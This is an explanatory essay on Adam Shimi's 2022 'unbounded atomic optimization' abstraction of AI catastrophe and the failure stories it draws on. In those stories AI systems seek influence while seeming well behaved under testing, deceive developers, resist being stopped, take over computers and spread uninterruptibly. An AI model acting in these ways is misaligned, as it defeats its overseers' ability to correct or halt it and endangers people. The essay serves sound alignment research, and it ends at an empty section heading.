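# Unbounded Atomic Optimization: Adam Shimi's 2022 Abstraction of AI Failure Stories

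## The ideas behind the post, 2020 to July 2022

Unbounded atomic optimization (UAO) is a general description of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In this description, a process pushes the physical world into a chosen set of states, its strength has no known limit, and nobody can in practice interrupt it. Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed UAO on 29 July 2022 in a post titled *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*.

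The post is part of the study of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Developers give a system a stated goal, or proxy, which may differ from what they want. The difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but alignment researchers worry about systems strong enough to reshape the world in pursuit of a wrong goal before anyone can correct it. They have told many stories of how that might happen. In the best known, which they call FOOM, an AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone before they can react. Other stories involve no sudden leap. Shimi wanted to know what the stories have in common.

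Shimi came to the subject from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together when messages arrive late or get lost. The field had many models of communication and no common framework for them. In *Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates From Elementary Behavioral Patterns*, Shimi, Hurault and Queinnec (2020) built the complicated models out of simple ones and translated them all into one mathematical form, a record of which messages reach each machine before it moves on to the next round. Two years later Shimi tried something similar with AI catastrophes, without the mathematics. He also took the word "atomic" from distributed computing.

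Conjecture (2022) announced its launch on 8 April 2022 as a venture-backed, for-profit company in London, founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Its research plans included the history and philosophy of alignment, with a promised series of posts on pluralism. Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was to manage a group of outside researchers whom the company would host. Conjecture's main outlet was to be the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish their work and criticize one another's. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, a larger community site about reasoning and AI. Most of what follows happened on these two sites, in informal essays and their comments.

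### Agreement behind the disputes

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began publishing a long series of chat logs, deliberately left almost unedited. In the first, the alignment pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI debated Richard Ngo of OpenAI, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Yudkowsky argued that humanity would need a "pivotal act", an action that stops every later AI from destroying the world. He thought any AI able to carry out such an act would have to search through possible futures and pick the ones that score well, and that such a search was dangerous by default. Ngo thought there might be safer ways to get the same help, such as an AI that only describes plans and leaves people to carry them out.

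Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance. He thought the essential technology already existed in models like GPT-3, and that its effects would grow gradually and predictably over decades as developers added computing power. Yudkowsky expected a surprise advance that would quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

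Neither dispute was settled. In the last log of the series, however, the researcher Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, declared "violent agreement" with a good part of the pessimistic case. He accepted that plans with a very large effect require reasoning about consequences, that this kind of reasoning is a major source of danger, and that people will build AI systems that do it. He disagreed with Yudkowsky on three other points. He thought that imperfect safety methods might keep working up to the level of intelligence at which they are needed, that the systems might have good enough goals without much effort, and that people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects.

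Scott Alexander (2022) noticed the same thing from outside when he explained the Ngo debate to a general readership in *Practically-a-book review*. He warned that both men took so much for granted that most of his readers would probably think they were crazy. They were arguing about what to do next, having both accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI was coming and might come suddenly, that it could destroy the world, and that it would probably malfunction catastrophically unless someone designed it not to.

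Shimi opened the UAO post with Alexander's remark and a private message from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth had been comparing views with Evan Hubinger, whose research started from quite different premises. Wentworth said the two would rank the good proposals very differently, but he thought they would roughly agree on which proposals offered "any hope at all". To qualify, a proposal had to contain some actual account of how it would keep AI from wiping out humanity. Soares had also just published an explanation of why he could see no current work that tackled the real problem. All this gave Shimi a hunch that much of the difficulty lay outside the details people were arguing about.

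The hunch is only modest evidence. Wentworth's message gives one side of a two-person conversation, and everyone in the MIRI logs had already decided that AI risk deserved their time. People who join a debate for that reason will share premises whether or not they are true. The agreement does support the narrower idea that these researchers shared a picture that none of their individual stories stated clearly.

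The logs also contain two complaints about abstraction. Ngo could not tell whether Yudkowsky's central notion, "consequentialism", was defined well enough to predict anything, and he asked for some way to separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Yudkowsky argued that optimists who describe a future AI only in general terms can picture it as powerful when asked about its power and as harmless when asked about its safety. A pessimist can do something similar by giving a general "process" whatever properties the disaster requires. Both complaints apply to the notion Shimi later proposed, because it is more general than Yudkowsky's.

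### Flint's account of optimization

Shimi took his sense of "optimization" in UAO from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). In computer science, optimization usually means a program that searches for the best value of some function. Flint wanted a definition that would also cover a team of people building a house, so he defined optimization by how physical systems behave. He describes an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, and continues to do so when disturbed. He calls the larger set the basin of attraction.

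In the house example, Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. Nearly all of the many possible starting arrangements of people and timber lead to a house that matches the blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. On a billiard table, by contrast, nudging one ball while the others are moving changes where they all come to rest. The builders can't recover from every disturbance, though, since a violent enough one would kill them all.

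Flint treats the thing that optimizes and the thing it acts on as one system, such as builders and the house they are building. Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization by starting from an agent with preferences and asking how unlikely such a good outcome would be without that agent. Flint's definition needs no agent, so it also covers a tree, which grows toward a certain form although no part of it is "doing" the optimizing. That breadth suited Shimi, who wanted his abstraction to cover disasters that arise from an economy as well as from a single machine.

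Shimi kept the physical world and the target set from Flint's definition. In his post, optimization means pushing the world into a given set of states, and any search inside a computer is only part of that. He dropped the basin of attraction and gave robustness a smaller role. For Flint, recovery from disturbance is what makes something an optimizing system. Shimi lists robustness as one of five factors that raise the amount of optimization a task needs, and he uses the word slightly differently, to mean that the world has to stay in the target set once it gets there.

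The change let Shimi treat optimization as a quantity, which he needed to ask whether it has a limit. He describes this quantity as the effort or force that a process applies, but admits that he has not properly defined it. Part of Flint's idea of robustness also reappears in Shimi's term "atomic", which describes a process that continues despite people's attempts to stop it. Those attempts are disturbances, so such a process is robust in Flint's sense.

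### Six assumptions

Shimi explained the worries behind "unbounded" and "atomic" in an essay of 6 June 2022, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning the hidden assumptions behind a theory or method. Shimi took the phrase from a French handbook of sociology by Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who took it from the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. A sociologist fails at it, for example, by asking children to sort their games into three categories and then treating the result as proof that the categories are real. Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers normally rely on but that he thought alignment researchers could not. Each also fails in some other field, but he believed that all six fail together only in alignment.

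Boundedness is the assumption that a problem's parameters have limits that one can estimate. The designer of a bridge works with a range of loads. Most cryptographers prove their systems secure against an attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody in 2022 could give a comparable limit for how much a future AI might be able to work out and change. The laws of physics set one, but it is too high for designers to use. "Unbounded" therefore means that the AI's strength, though finite, has no known limit low enough to design around.

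Shimi claims that a missing limit changes the kind of solution one has to look for, and cryptography supports this. The ciphers in everyday use would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power. An old method, the one-time pad, would remain secure, but it needs a secret key as long as the message, which rules it out for most purposes. Distributed computing was a more encouraging precedent for Shimi, because its theorists routinely design for networks in which a message may take any length of time to arrive.

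He allowed three honest responses to a missing bound. Researchers can find a solution that works at any strength, discover a real bound that is low enough to be useful and solve the problem below it, or impose a bound and solve the problem below that. He ruled out assuming a bound because it makes a proof go through, which he called "not an argument, just a wish". The second and third responses matter for judging UAO because they let someone accept the whole analysis and still think the danger manageable, as long as they can show where the bound comes from.

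Iteration is the assumption that one can safely try, fail and try again. Shimi's example is the Apollo program. The Saturn V rocket's engines shook, secondary engines blew up, and metal sheets warped under simulated space temperatures. The engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could and kept fixing it until it stopped breaking. Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt. They must either solve the problem before they run the system or find guarantees that trial and error is safe with a system that strong. Shimi considered such a guarantee nearly equivalent to a solution.

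The June essay already uses the term "atomic" optimization, meaning optimization that cannot be interrupted. Shimi argued that iteration fails partly because people cannot step in while the process is running, and partly because strong optimization could do irreparable harm in a single try, whether or not anyone could have halted it. The word "atomic" in UAO covers only the first reason. The second depends on the strength of the process, a connection Shimi made himself when he observed that without a bound nobody can say how bad a failed first try would be.

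In July, Shimi credited conversations with Flint for his realization that he needed the atomicity condition. An essay from April mentions only "unbounded optimization", so he seems to have added "atomic" between April and June. This timing is consistent with his account if the conversations took place by then.

The remaining four assumptions are more technical, and none of them contributed a word to the name UAO. Direct access means that researchers can experiment on the thing they study. No system of the relevant strength existed in 2022, so alignment researchers, like geologists and archaeologists, lacked direct access to what they studied. They could wait until such systems arrive and study them then, but that works only if iteration is safe. Relaxed ergodicity means that one can predict a system's future by averaging over what it might do now, as physicists do for gas in a box. This method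 fails under strong optimization, which makes improbable states of the world probable.

Shimi used "closedness" to mean that one can study a phenomenon in isolation. This can fail in computer security, where an attacker can sometimes extract a secret by measuring how much power a processor draws, a detail that the mathematical model of the cipher leaves out. The "Newtonian" assumption is that a system responds to a push in a simple, predictable way. Cancer cells may violate it by adapting to use other signaling pathways when some are blocked. Shimi admitted that this was the assumption he had named and described least well, and a commenter under the essay could not tell whether he meant that complex systems are hard to predict or that a strong optimizer will find whatever path remains open. Only the second concern is specific to optimization.

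Shimi wanted to keep readers from relying on one of the assumptions without noticing. He said he was not trying to convince them that they were doomed, and anyone who thought an assumption held was welcome to argue for it. In an appendix, he gave Conjecture's stronger position, that all six assumptions would break by default. The essay supports the milder claim better than the stronger one. Its examples from bridges, rockets and tumors show that each assumption can fail and that failure is harmful. Analogies do not show whether all six will fail for the AI systems that people actually build, which is an empirical question.

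### Productive mistakes and plural versions of a problem

Two more of Shimi's ideas explain what sort of thing he took UAO to be. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022), published the day after Conjecture's launch, begins with his admission that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal, though he thought the field was making progress. The phrase "productive mistake" adapts a remark by the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. Copernicus's system at first predicted the planets' motions less accurately than Ptolemy's, but astronomers learned more by building on it.

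Several readers objected that the history of science makes this view look better than it is. One pointed out that much of what looks like garbage at first is garbage, and another added that a wrong idea that turns out to be useful for some other purpose doesn't help people who must solve one particular problem. Shimi gave no rule for telling a productive mistake from an ordinary one in advance. In a footnote, he wrote that he was working on an abstraction of the alignment problem, meant to generate new approaches and to show how the existing ones relate.

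The other idea is operationalization pluralism, which Shimi set out on 27 July, two days before the UAO post. An operationalization is a choice of assumptions and details that turns a general problem into one people can work on, and pluralism means pursuing several such choices at once. His model was nineteenth-century chemistry. Chemists could measure that water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, but they needed the weights of the atoms to work out its formula, and a formula to work out the weights. Some defined atoms by weight, others by the volumes of gases or by which substances could replace others in a compound. Each group made progress on the substances that suited its method, and by the 1860s chemists could combine the results into one consistent system.

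Work of this kind needs a problem statement that allows several versions while ensuring they are all versions of the same problem. Shimi offered UAO as one candidate.

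## What the post of 29 July 2022 argues

In Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), Shimi describes alignment as the problem of dealing with optimization that is unbounded and atomic. Optimization here means pushing the world toward a target set. It is unbounded if it is finite but has no known limit, and atomic if it happens "as in one step" because nobody can interrupt it in practice.

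Shimi also needs a notion of how much optimization a task takes, and he names five things that can increase it. He gives no example, so this paragraph uses heating a building. A smaller target set takes more effort to hit, so holding the temperature within a tenth of a degree is harder than holding it within five. A more distant target also takes more effort, for instance if the building starts out frozen. A stronger guarantee adds effort because the heating has to keep working through power cuts. Robustness adds effort too, since in Shimi's sense it means keeping the building warm for years after it first warms up. Finally, a finer description of the states may add effort, for instance if the instructions give a temperature for every corner of every room instead of just an average.

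The list helps to compare two versions of one task, but it provides no unit, so we can't use it to judge whether heating a building takes more optimization than winning an election. *The ground of optimization* offers some quantities that are easier to measure, such as the size of the disturbance a system can absorb, but they describe stability, and a very stable system can have almost no effect on the world, like a ball at the bottom of a deep valley. *Defining optimization*, an undated account by a research group, lists finding a definition among the group's core research problems. The group hopes that practical methods of detecting optimization might also measure its strength.

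People, animals, institutions and economies all optimize, but Shimi considers them severely bounded. Even emperors with "absolute" power died, could not enforce their will for thousands of years, and mostly had no better dental care than paupers. His examples of unbounded optimization are the stock one of an AI that turns everything within its reach into paperclips and a less familiar one about manipulation. People can persuade each other only so far, but if an AI could put any amount of optimization into persuasion, nobody could be sure that any belief would withstand it. Shimi compares safety measures to cathedral buttresses, which hold only against forces in the range their builders had in mind.

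Both examples go beyond his definition, which requires only that nobody know how strong the AI will get. In the examples, the AI is strong enough to remake everything within reach. The difference matters a good deal to anyone predicting what will happen, but little to an engineer who has to guarantee safety.

### Terms from distributed computing

In distributed computing, an operation is atomic if no other process can observe it partly done. Suppose two programs each add one to a shared counter that starts at zero. If both read the zero before either writes its result, both write one, and one addition is lost. Atomic additions prevent this because, to each program, the other's addition is always either finished or not yet begun.

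Engineers work hard to make operations atomic, and they usually want to be able to cancel them too. A database can abandon an atomic operation that fails partway and leave the data unchanged. Shimi keeps only the idea that nobody can interrupt the process. Optimization can be atomic in his sense even if people watch it for years, and even if stopping it is physically possible but would take enormous resources or an agreement that people can't reach.

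"Unbounded" describes message delays. In a synchronous network, where the designers know the longest possible delay, each machine can wait that long and know that no more messages are coming. *Characterization and Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates for Asynchronous Message-Passing Models* (Shimi, Hurault and Queinnec, 2020) studies what to do when there is no such limit. If at most F out of n machines can crash, each machine can safely wait for n − F messages before it moves on, though it may miss some that arrive late. The same rule fails if F + 1 machines can crash, because a machine might wait forever for one last message. Without the limit, designers need a separate rule for each set of assumptions.

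The most famous result about unbounded delays, which Shimi's post does not mention, shows how much a missing limit can change. Several machines each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of the two. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that if message delay has no limit and even one machine may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the machines ever decide. Their other assumptions make the task easier than in practice, since every message arrives intact and exactly once, and a faulty machine stops and never sends false messages. Agreement still can't be guaranteed because the other machines cannot tell whether a silent machine has stopped or is just slow.

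The proof shows how the outcome can stay open forever. It starts from a position where the machines could still reach either answer. Such a position must exist, because otherwise there would be two positions, differing only in one machine's value, where one always led to 0 and the other to 1. But if that machine crashed immediately, the rest could run identically from both positions and would have to give the same answer. Fischer and colleagues then show that whichever message is due next, some order of deliveries lets it arrive and still leaves both answers possible. Repeating this step delivers every message without the machines ever deciding.

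A later result comes closer to Shimi's definition, which says only that the limit is unknown. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) considered networks where delay has a fixed limit that the designers don't know. They showed that the machines can then agree as long as fewer than half of them crash. They ruled out guessing the limit, because if the guess were too low, all the machines could soon count as faulty. Their procedures work whatever the limit is, and a high limit only makes the machines take longer.

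Together the two results support Shimi's view that a missing limit changes which solutions can work, but they don't suggest that nothing will work. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems might still have practical solutions, given more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. However, people who underestimate an AI might not get another chance, whereas a network that underestimates a delay can recover by waiting.

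### Why the world might be moving toward UAO

Shimi thinks unboundedness "follows straightforwardly from technological progress". His reasoning is that people keep getting better at reshaping the world, AI is an especially strong way of doing it, and nobody knows where the improvement will stop. He adds that new ways of thinking about a problem have produced huge gains in the past. This is a good argument that the limit is unknown, but weaker evidence that it is very high. Shimi moves from the first claim to the second when he calls the result "massively unbounded optimization".

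Shimi finds three sources of atomicity in existing arguments about AI risk, one of which is speed. Computers already do many things far faster than people, so people have a reason to hand them more work. Human supervisors then become the slowest part of the system, and a company getting good results is tempted to remove the supervisors.

Another source is inscrutability. Developers would like to understand their systems, but understanding is slow and expensive, and they can get impressive results without it. Competition rewards those who skip it. Developers end up unable to check their systems during operation, even where nothing physically prevents a check. Not understanding a system doesn't by itself stop anyone from switching it off, but it removes the warning that would prompt them to. Inscrutability therefore makes a process hard to interrupt only when the harm is also hard to see from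 outside.

The remaining source is the difficulty of coordination. If stopping a process requires a decision by the whole economy, or an agreement not to use some type of model, each participant gains by continuing while the others stop. Shimi expects an arms race, since those who continue can collect all the benefits if they survive.

These sources vary in degree. A company can leave more or fewer people in the loop, and a treaty can cover more or fewer countries. Shimi writes of optimization becoming "more and more atomic", although his definition makes atomicity sound like something a process either has or lacks. His argument supports the gradual version, because he identifies pressures that make interruption harder. Some of these pressures result from choices that companies or governments could make differently, though with drawbacks.

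Shimi also uses unboundedness and atomicity to answer Flint's question of how aligning AI differs from aligning other things. People use property rights and laws to align a society, incentives to align a company, habits to align their own behavior, and selective breeding to align animals. Flint considered AI's speed and its ability to modify itself, among other things, before settling on the unusual precision that aligning AI demands. Shimi answers that only AI combines unbounded with atomic optimization. A society or a breed of dog may change a great deal over time, but slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, much as cathedral builders could watch cracks form over decades and repair them.

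The answer works well for dogs and habits but less well for economies, because Shimi also counts a runaway economy among the ways UAO could come about. Whether a society falls on the safe side of his line depends on how fast it moves and how much of it people have automated, so one of his examples can fall on either side.

### Loose targets

UAO is not enough to cause a disaster, in Shimi's view. The outcome also depends on the proxy, and he works through two types.

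Some proxies are modest requests, such as "Make me rich". Shimi calls them overapproximations, because the target set contains far more states than the ones the person wants. If being rich means having a ten-digit bank balance, the target set includes states in which the account holder is dead or computers cover the Earth and keep track of the account. The proxy also requires the process to reach the target with high probability and to make the result last.

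Shimi's main example is a goal of producing 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, which he puts at about twice the output at the time. Ordinary factories could meet this goal, but even then, further optimization can make success more certain and more lasting. One way to make it more certain is to aim for whichever part of the target set is easiest to control, such as a world rebuilt for making paperclips, with no people to interfere.

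Shimi recognizes this as a case of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) for the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to keep itself running and to prevent anyone from changing that goal.

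The post gives no reliability figures, but a simple calculation shows how demanding a lasting target can be. Suppose production has a 1% chance of falling short in any given year, independently of other years. The chance of going 100 years without a shortfall is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a yearly risk of about 0.01%. Spare machines and a good stock of steel might be enough to keep the yearly risk at 1%. To reach 0.01%, the process also has to guard against wars, changes of government, and the possibility that Americans decide they have enough paperclips and close the factories.

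Even so, 0.01% is a definite number, and a process that reaches it with backup factories in several states has done all the proxy required. Shimi's argument depends on the process spending its spare optimization on greater certainty anyway. He assumes this when he writes that optimization "is increasingly spent on reliability and robustness" as it grows.

The assumption holds for an agent that wants the highest possible probability of success. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it does better to check again than to stop, because it can never be completely sure. The same summary mentions preferences that give an agent less reason to accumulate resources, including aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals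 that need few resources to fulfill.

An agent that accepts any result above a threshold, known as a satisficer, has no built-in reason to prefer extra certainty. A commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* noted that it is indifferent between two options that both clear the threshold, so it needs a tie-breaking rule to choose. This indifference does not make it safe. Another commenter there warned that an easy way to clear a threshold may be to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can, and that the helper may keep going after the threshold is met. Researchers are working on alternatives, such as the algorithms in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a set figure.

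So the modest request is dangerous mainly if something in the system maximizes the probability of fulfilling it. In that case, the loose-target argument is closer to Shimi's other argument, about maximizing, than the request's innocent wording makes it seem.

### Utility maximization

A utility function gives each state of the world a score, and under a utility-maximizing proxy, the goal is the highest score. Shimi fits this into his definition of optimization by taking the states with the highest score as the target set. His "current best guess" is that such a proxy leads to catastrophe under two conditions.

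The first condition, which he calls "beyond the goal", is that the states people have in mind when they choose the utility function score far below the maximum. Someone who asks an AI to maximize their money is probably imagining a large fortune, not a universe converted into computers that store one gigantic number. The second condition, the "terrible upper set", is that every state at or above some physically reachable score is terrible for people.

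The argument depends mainly on the upper-set condition. If every state above the threshold is terrible, the states people want must lie below it, and therefore below the maximum. "Beyond the goal" adds that they lie far below, which helps to explain why the person choosing the function might never think about the top of the scale. It also allows for a middle range in which there is more money or more paperclips than anyone asked for, but no catastrophe.

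Shimi writes that from these conditions "it follows that UAO will push us into the terrible upper set", but this conclusion is too strong. Suppose that reaching the threshold takes a certain amount of optimization. If a process is unbounded in Shimi's sense, nobody knows a limit on how much optimization it will apply, so nobody can rule out that it will reach the threshold. But the lack of a known limit is no reason to expect that it will.

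Shimi could repair the argument in two ways. He could add a premise that the process will become strong enough, and defend it with evidence about AI progress and about how much optimization it takes to reach the threshold. Or he could settle for the conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety. That conclusion follows from his definitions and is enough to justify a lot of caution when the possible loss is human extinction, but it doesn't support a prediction of doom.

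Both proxy arguments also rely on atomicity. If people could halt the process in the middle range, they would notice paperclips piling up and turn it off. In the loose-target case, becoming hard to stop would help the process secure its output, so atomicity could result from strong optimization as well as be present from the start.

Shimi then lists places to intervene. People can change the proxy so that it has better properties, or question whether realistic proxies have the dangerous properties. They can fill in the details of how the optimization works and look for a step that fails. For loose targets, they can also ask how strong the incentives toward extreme certainty are, which is where research on satisficers belongs. He also suggests that pessimists try dropping some of the conditions to see whether the argument still holds.

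All of these suggestions take UAO as given. The list does not include keeping optimization below a known limit or preserving people's ability to interrupt it, although Shimi had accepted an imposed bound as a legitimate response in his June essay.

### A map of alignment research

Shimi also treats UAO as a general problem that existing research programs narrow in different ways. Some researchers assume a particular kind of AI. Those working on prosaic alignment, the approach associated with Christiano, assume that the dangerous optimization will come from neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. Steve Byrnes assumes that it will come from AI that uses the learning algorithms of the human neocortex.

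Such assumptions give researchers something to work with. Shimi compares this to programming, where a program can do little with a value of unknown type but much more with one known to be a list. If researchers assume that the AI is a neural network, they can ask whether it might manipulate its own training, a question that has a small literature under the name "gradient hacking". Shimi warns that the chosen case may be much easier than the real one, or may be a different problem altogether. He thinks the latter happens when people in machine learning solve purely bounded optimization problems and have no account of how their solutions would help with UAO.

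Other researchers leave the type of AI open and study a single intervention in the abstract. Wentworth looks for exact concepts that could capture human values, so that developers would not need a proxy. Stuart Armstrong studies how to extend values when strong optimization changes the world so much that the old concepts no longer apply. Shimi wants more work like this, but warns that it resembles basic science and that drawing practical conclusions from it is hard.

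A third way to start is with a tool. Vanessa Kosoy uses computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from limited data and computing time. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere use decision theory. The danger is choosing a field that has little to do with alignment, or one that turns alignment into another problem nobody can solve. Shimi nevertheless wants researchers to try as many analogies as possible, provided they have reason to expect progress from each.

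The groups overlap. Byrnes also appears under tools because his program draws on neuroscience. Critch appears there too, though Shimi first lists his work on economic processes as a choice of what kind of system does the optimizing. Shimi also admits that these researchers usually picked a type of AI because they thought someone might well build it, and that most did not begin with a general problem and then select an assumption.

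Shimi writes that UAO "rederives known operationalizations" when one adds assumptions, and that researchers could generate new ones by adding assumptions nobody has tried. However, every program he names already existed. Known programs are fairly easy to sort under a heading as general as UAO, because it rules out so little. A research direction that someone found by starting from UAO would be much better evidence that the method works.

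## The failure stories it covers, from 2008 to 2025

Shimi names four sources for the pattern he calls UAO: Yudkowsky's FOOM, Paul Christiano's picture of gradual failure, Evan Hubinger's argument that advanced AIs will resemble one another, and Andrew Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs), which are social or economic processes that continue regardless of which agents carry them out. In the Conjecture post, Shimi goes further and claims that almost any story of AI catastrophe still works if its specific mechanism is replaced with UAO. The four sources support this claim to very different degrees.

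### FOOM

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about FOOM in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Alexander summarizes this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* as many people building on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull away from everyone else.

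In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the debate, Yudkowsky explains the mechanism with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total earned grows linearly, y = mt. If the interest buys more bonds, growth is proportional to the current total, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. Human researchers improve their tools but not their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own program improves the thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate past human ability, because a smooth middle course would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

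Extra hardware could set off the acceleration. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, every later improvement applies to all the new machines.

One commenter objected that the equation holds for any growth rate, so it can't show that growth will be fast. At 2% a year, for example, a quantity takes about 35 years to double. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the rate as the open question. He compares a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. If k is slightly above one, growth is gradual (roughly the view he attributes to Hanson), and people have some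 chance to react. If k is far above one, the reaction explodes. In the explosive scenario, the AI improves its software, buys or steals more hardware, learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and faster processors.

Both ideas in UAO, the unbounded and the atomic, appear in Yudkowsky's writing. In 2008 he wrote that physics must limit what an AI can do, but that very high limits would not change his prediction, which is close to what Shimi means by "unbounded". In 2013 he added that strategies in which people react to AIs, restrain them or punish them are unlikely to succeed in the long run.

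Yudkowsky left aside whether an effective monitoring system might prevent the explosion, so that he could study how fast an AI could grow if nothing held it back. His example of Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor in Chicago shows why this omission matters. The reaction grew exponentially, doubling every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. He understood the reaction, and it was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once with the same multiplication factor, k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky also notes that a reactor doesn't try to push its control rod back out, whereas an AI pursuing a goal may work around an obstacle. FOOM is therefore atomic because the AI is fast and resists being stopped, neither of which is guaranteed by exponential growth.

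### Catastrophe without a leap

Christiano (2019) wrote *What failure looks like* to replace the picture of one AI that takes its makers by surprise. The first part of his story begins with the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they can't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to use trial and error to help Bob figure out whether he should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goals.

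Companies then pursue profit, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces raise the public's reported sense of security, increasingly by hiding their failures. For a while people notice such problems and correct the proxies. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people use trial and error for them too, again optimizing for something easy to measure. Human intentions gradually lose their influence over society's direction, possibly without a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

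Christiano explicitly describes the uninterruptible part. Some countries may "put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Shimi is right that this is a coordination problem, but that is only half of the explanation. In Christiano's story, educated people also disagree, with good arguments on both sides, about whether the situation is bad at all, so they could not agree to stop even if stopping did little economic or military harm. The unbounded part is mostly Shimi's reading. Christiano's story requires AI-driven persuasion and planning to outgrow human reasoning, but he doesn't discuss how much further they might go.

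In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence, which is useful for a wide variety of goals. Training may not weed these systems out, because it rewards good performance, and performing well is a sensible strategy for a system that seeks influence. Tests for good behavior can make this worse by favoring the systems best at seeming well behaved. These systems stay useful while people could still recover from their failure. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, their failure disturbs others, and the collapse spreads. Afterwards people face capable, influence-seeking systems they probably can't remove.

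Coordination matters less to the ending of Christiano's story than Shimi suggests, because the collapse is sudden and agreement would by then come too late. Shimi lists the story among those whose atomicity comes from the difficulty of agreeing to stop, "instead of speed". That describes the years before the collapse, when reducing society's dependence on automation would be expensive and somebody would have to organize it.

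Hubinger's December 2020 post is the hardest of the four to fit into Shimi's abstraction. He argues that the first advanced AIs will probably be very similar to each other. Training such a system will cost far more than running it, so the developer can deploy many copies, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. A government that insists on its own system will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first systems to build their successors, passing on whatever goals the first systems have.

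If the first system has good goals, its copies and successors probably will too, and their similarity becomes a protection, so the argument is not yet a failure story. Hubinger concludes that the first system's goals matter enormously. He also says that similarity implies nothing about whether progress will be fast or whether one group will control it. He doesn't specify a target set or claim anything about how strong the systems will become.

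This failure occurs only if the first system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training. Its copies could then wait and turn on people together, leaving no chance to recover. That would be hard to interrupt because the AIs coordinate well, whereas Shimi attributes the atomicity to people coordinating badly. A commenter disputed Hubinger's mechanism, replying that systems with the same design may still differ after developers adapt them to different tasks, and that people are built very much alike yet often fail to cooperate.

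Critch's story fits Shimi's abstraction best. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) introduces RAAPs with a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Critch's main example of a dangerous RAAP is competitive pressure to produce.

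In his "production web", software companies sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that automate negotiate faster and cut costs, so the rest have to follow. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin trading mainly with one another, until as a group they need nothing from other firms. Software and robots replace nearly all of their human workers within a few years. The firms abandon ordinary banks for faster digital currencies, which leaves regulators without useful records. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers in court. By the time everyone understands that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The firms eventually use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

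Critch then varies the roles in the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the new firms, and stricter countries must do the same or lose importance. Governments in that version cannot shut down the web without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. Critch states outright that the process is uninterruptible and explains why. He makes no such explicit claim about its strength, though competition keeps rewarding faster production and he describes no point at which this would stop.

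Critch varied the characters in his stories and kept the process the same, as Shimi did on a larger scale a year later. Critch also varied the speed. In his fast version, automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency cover the Earth with self-copying factories little more than a year after they launch.

### Two stories from 2025

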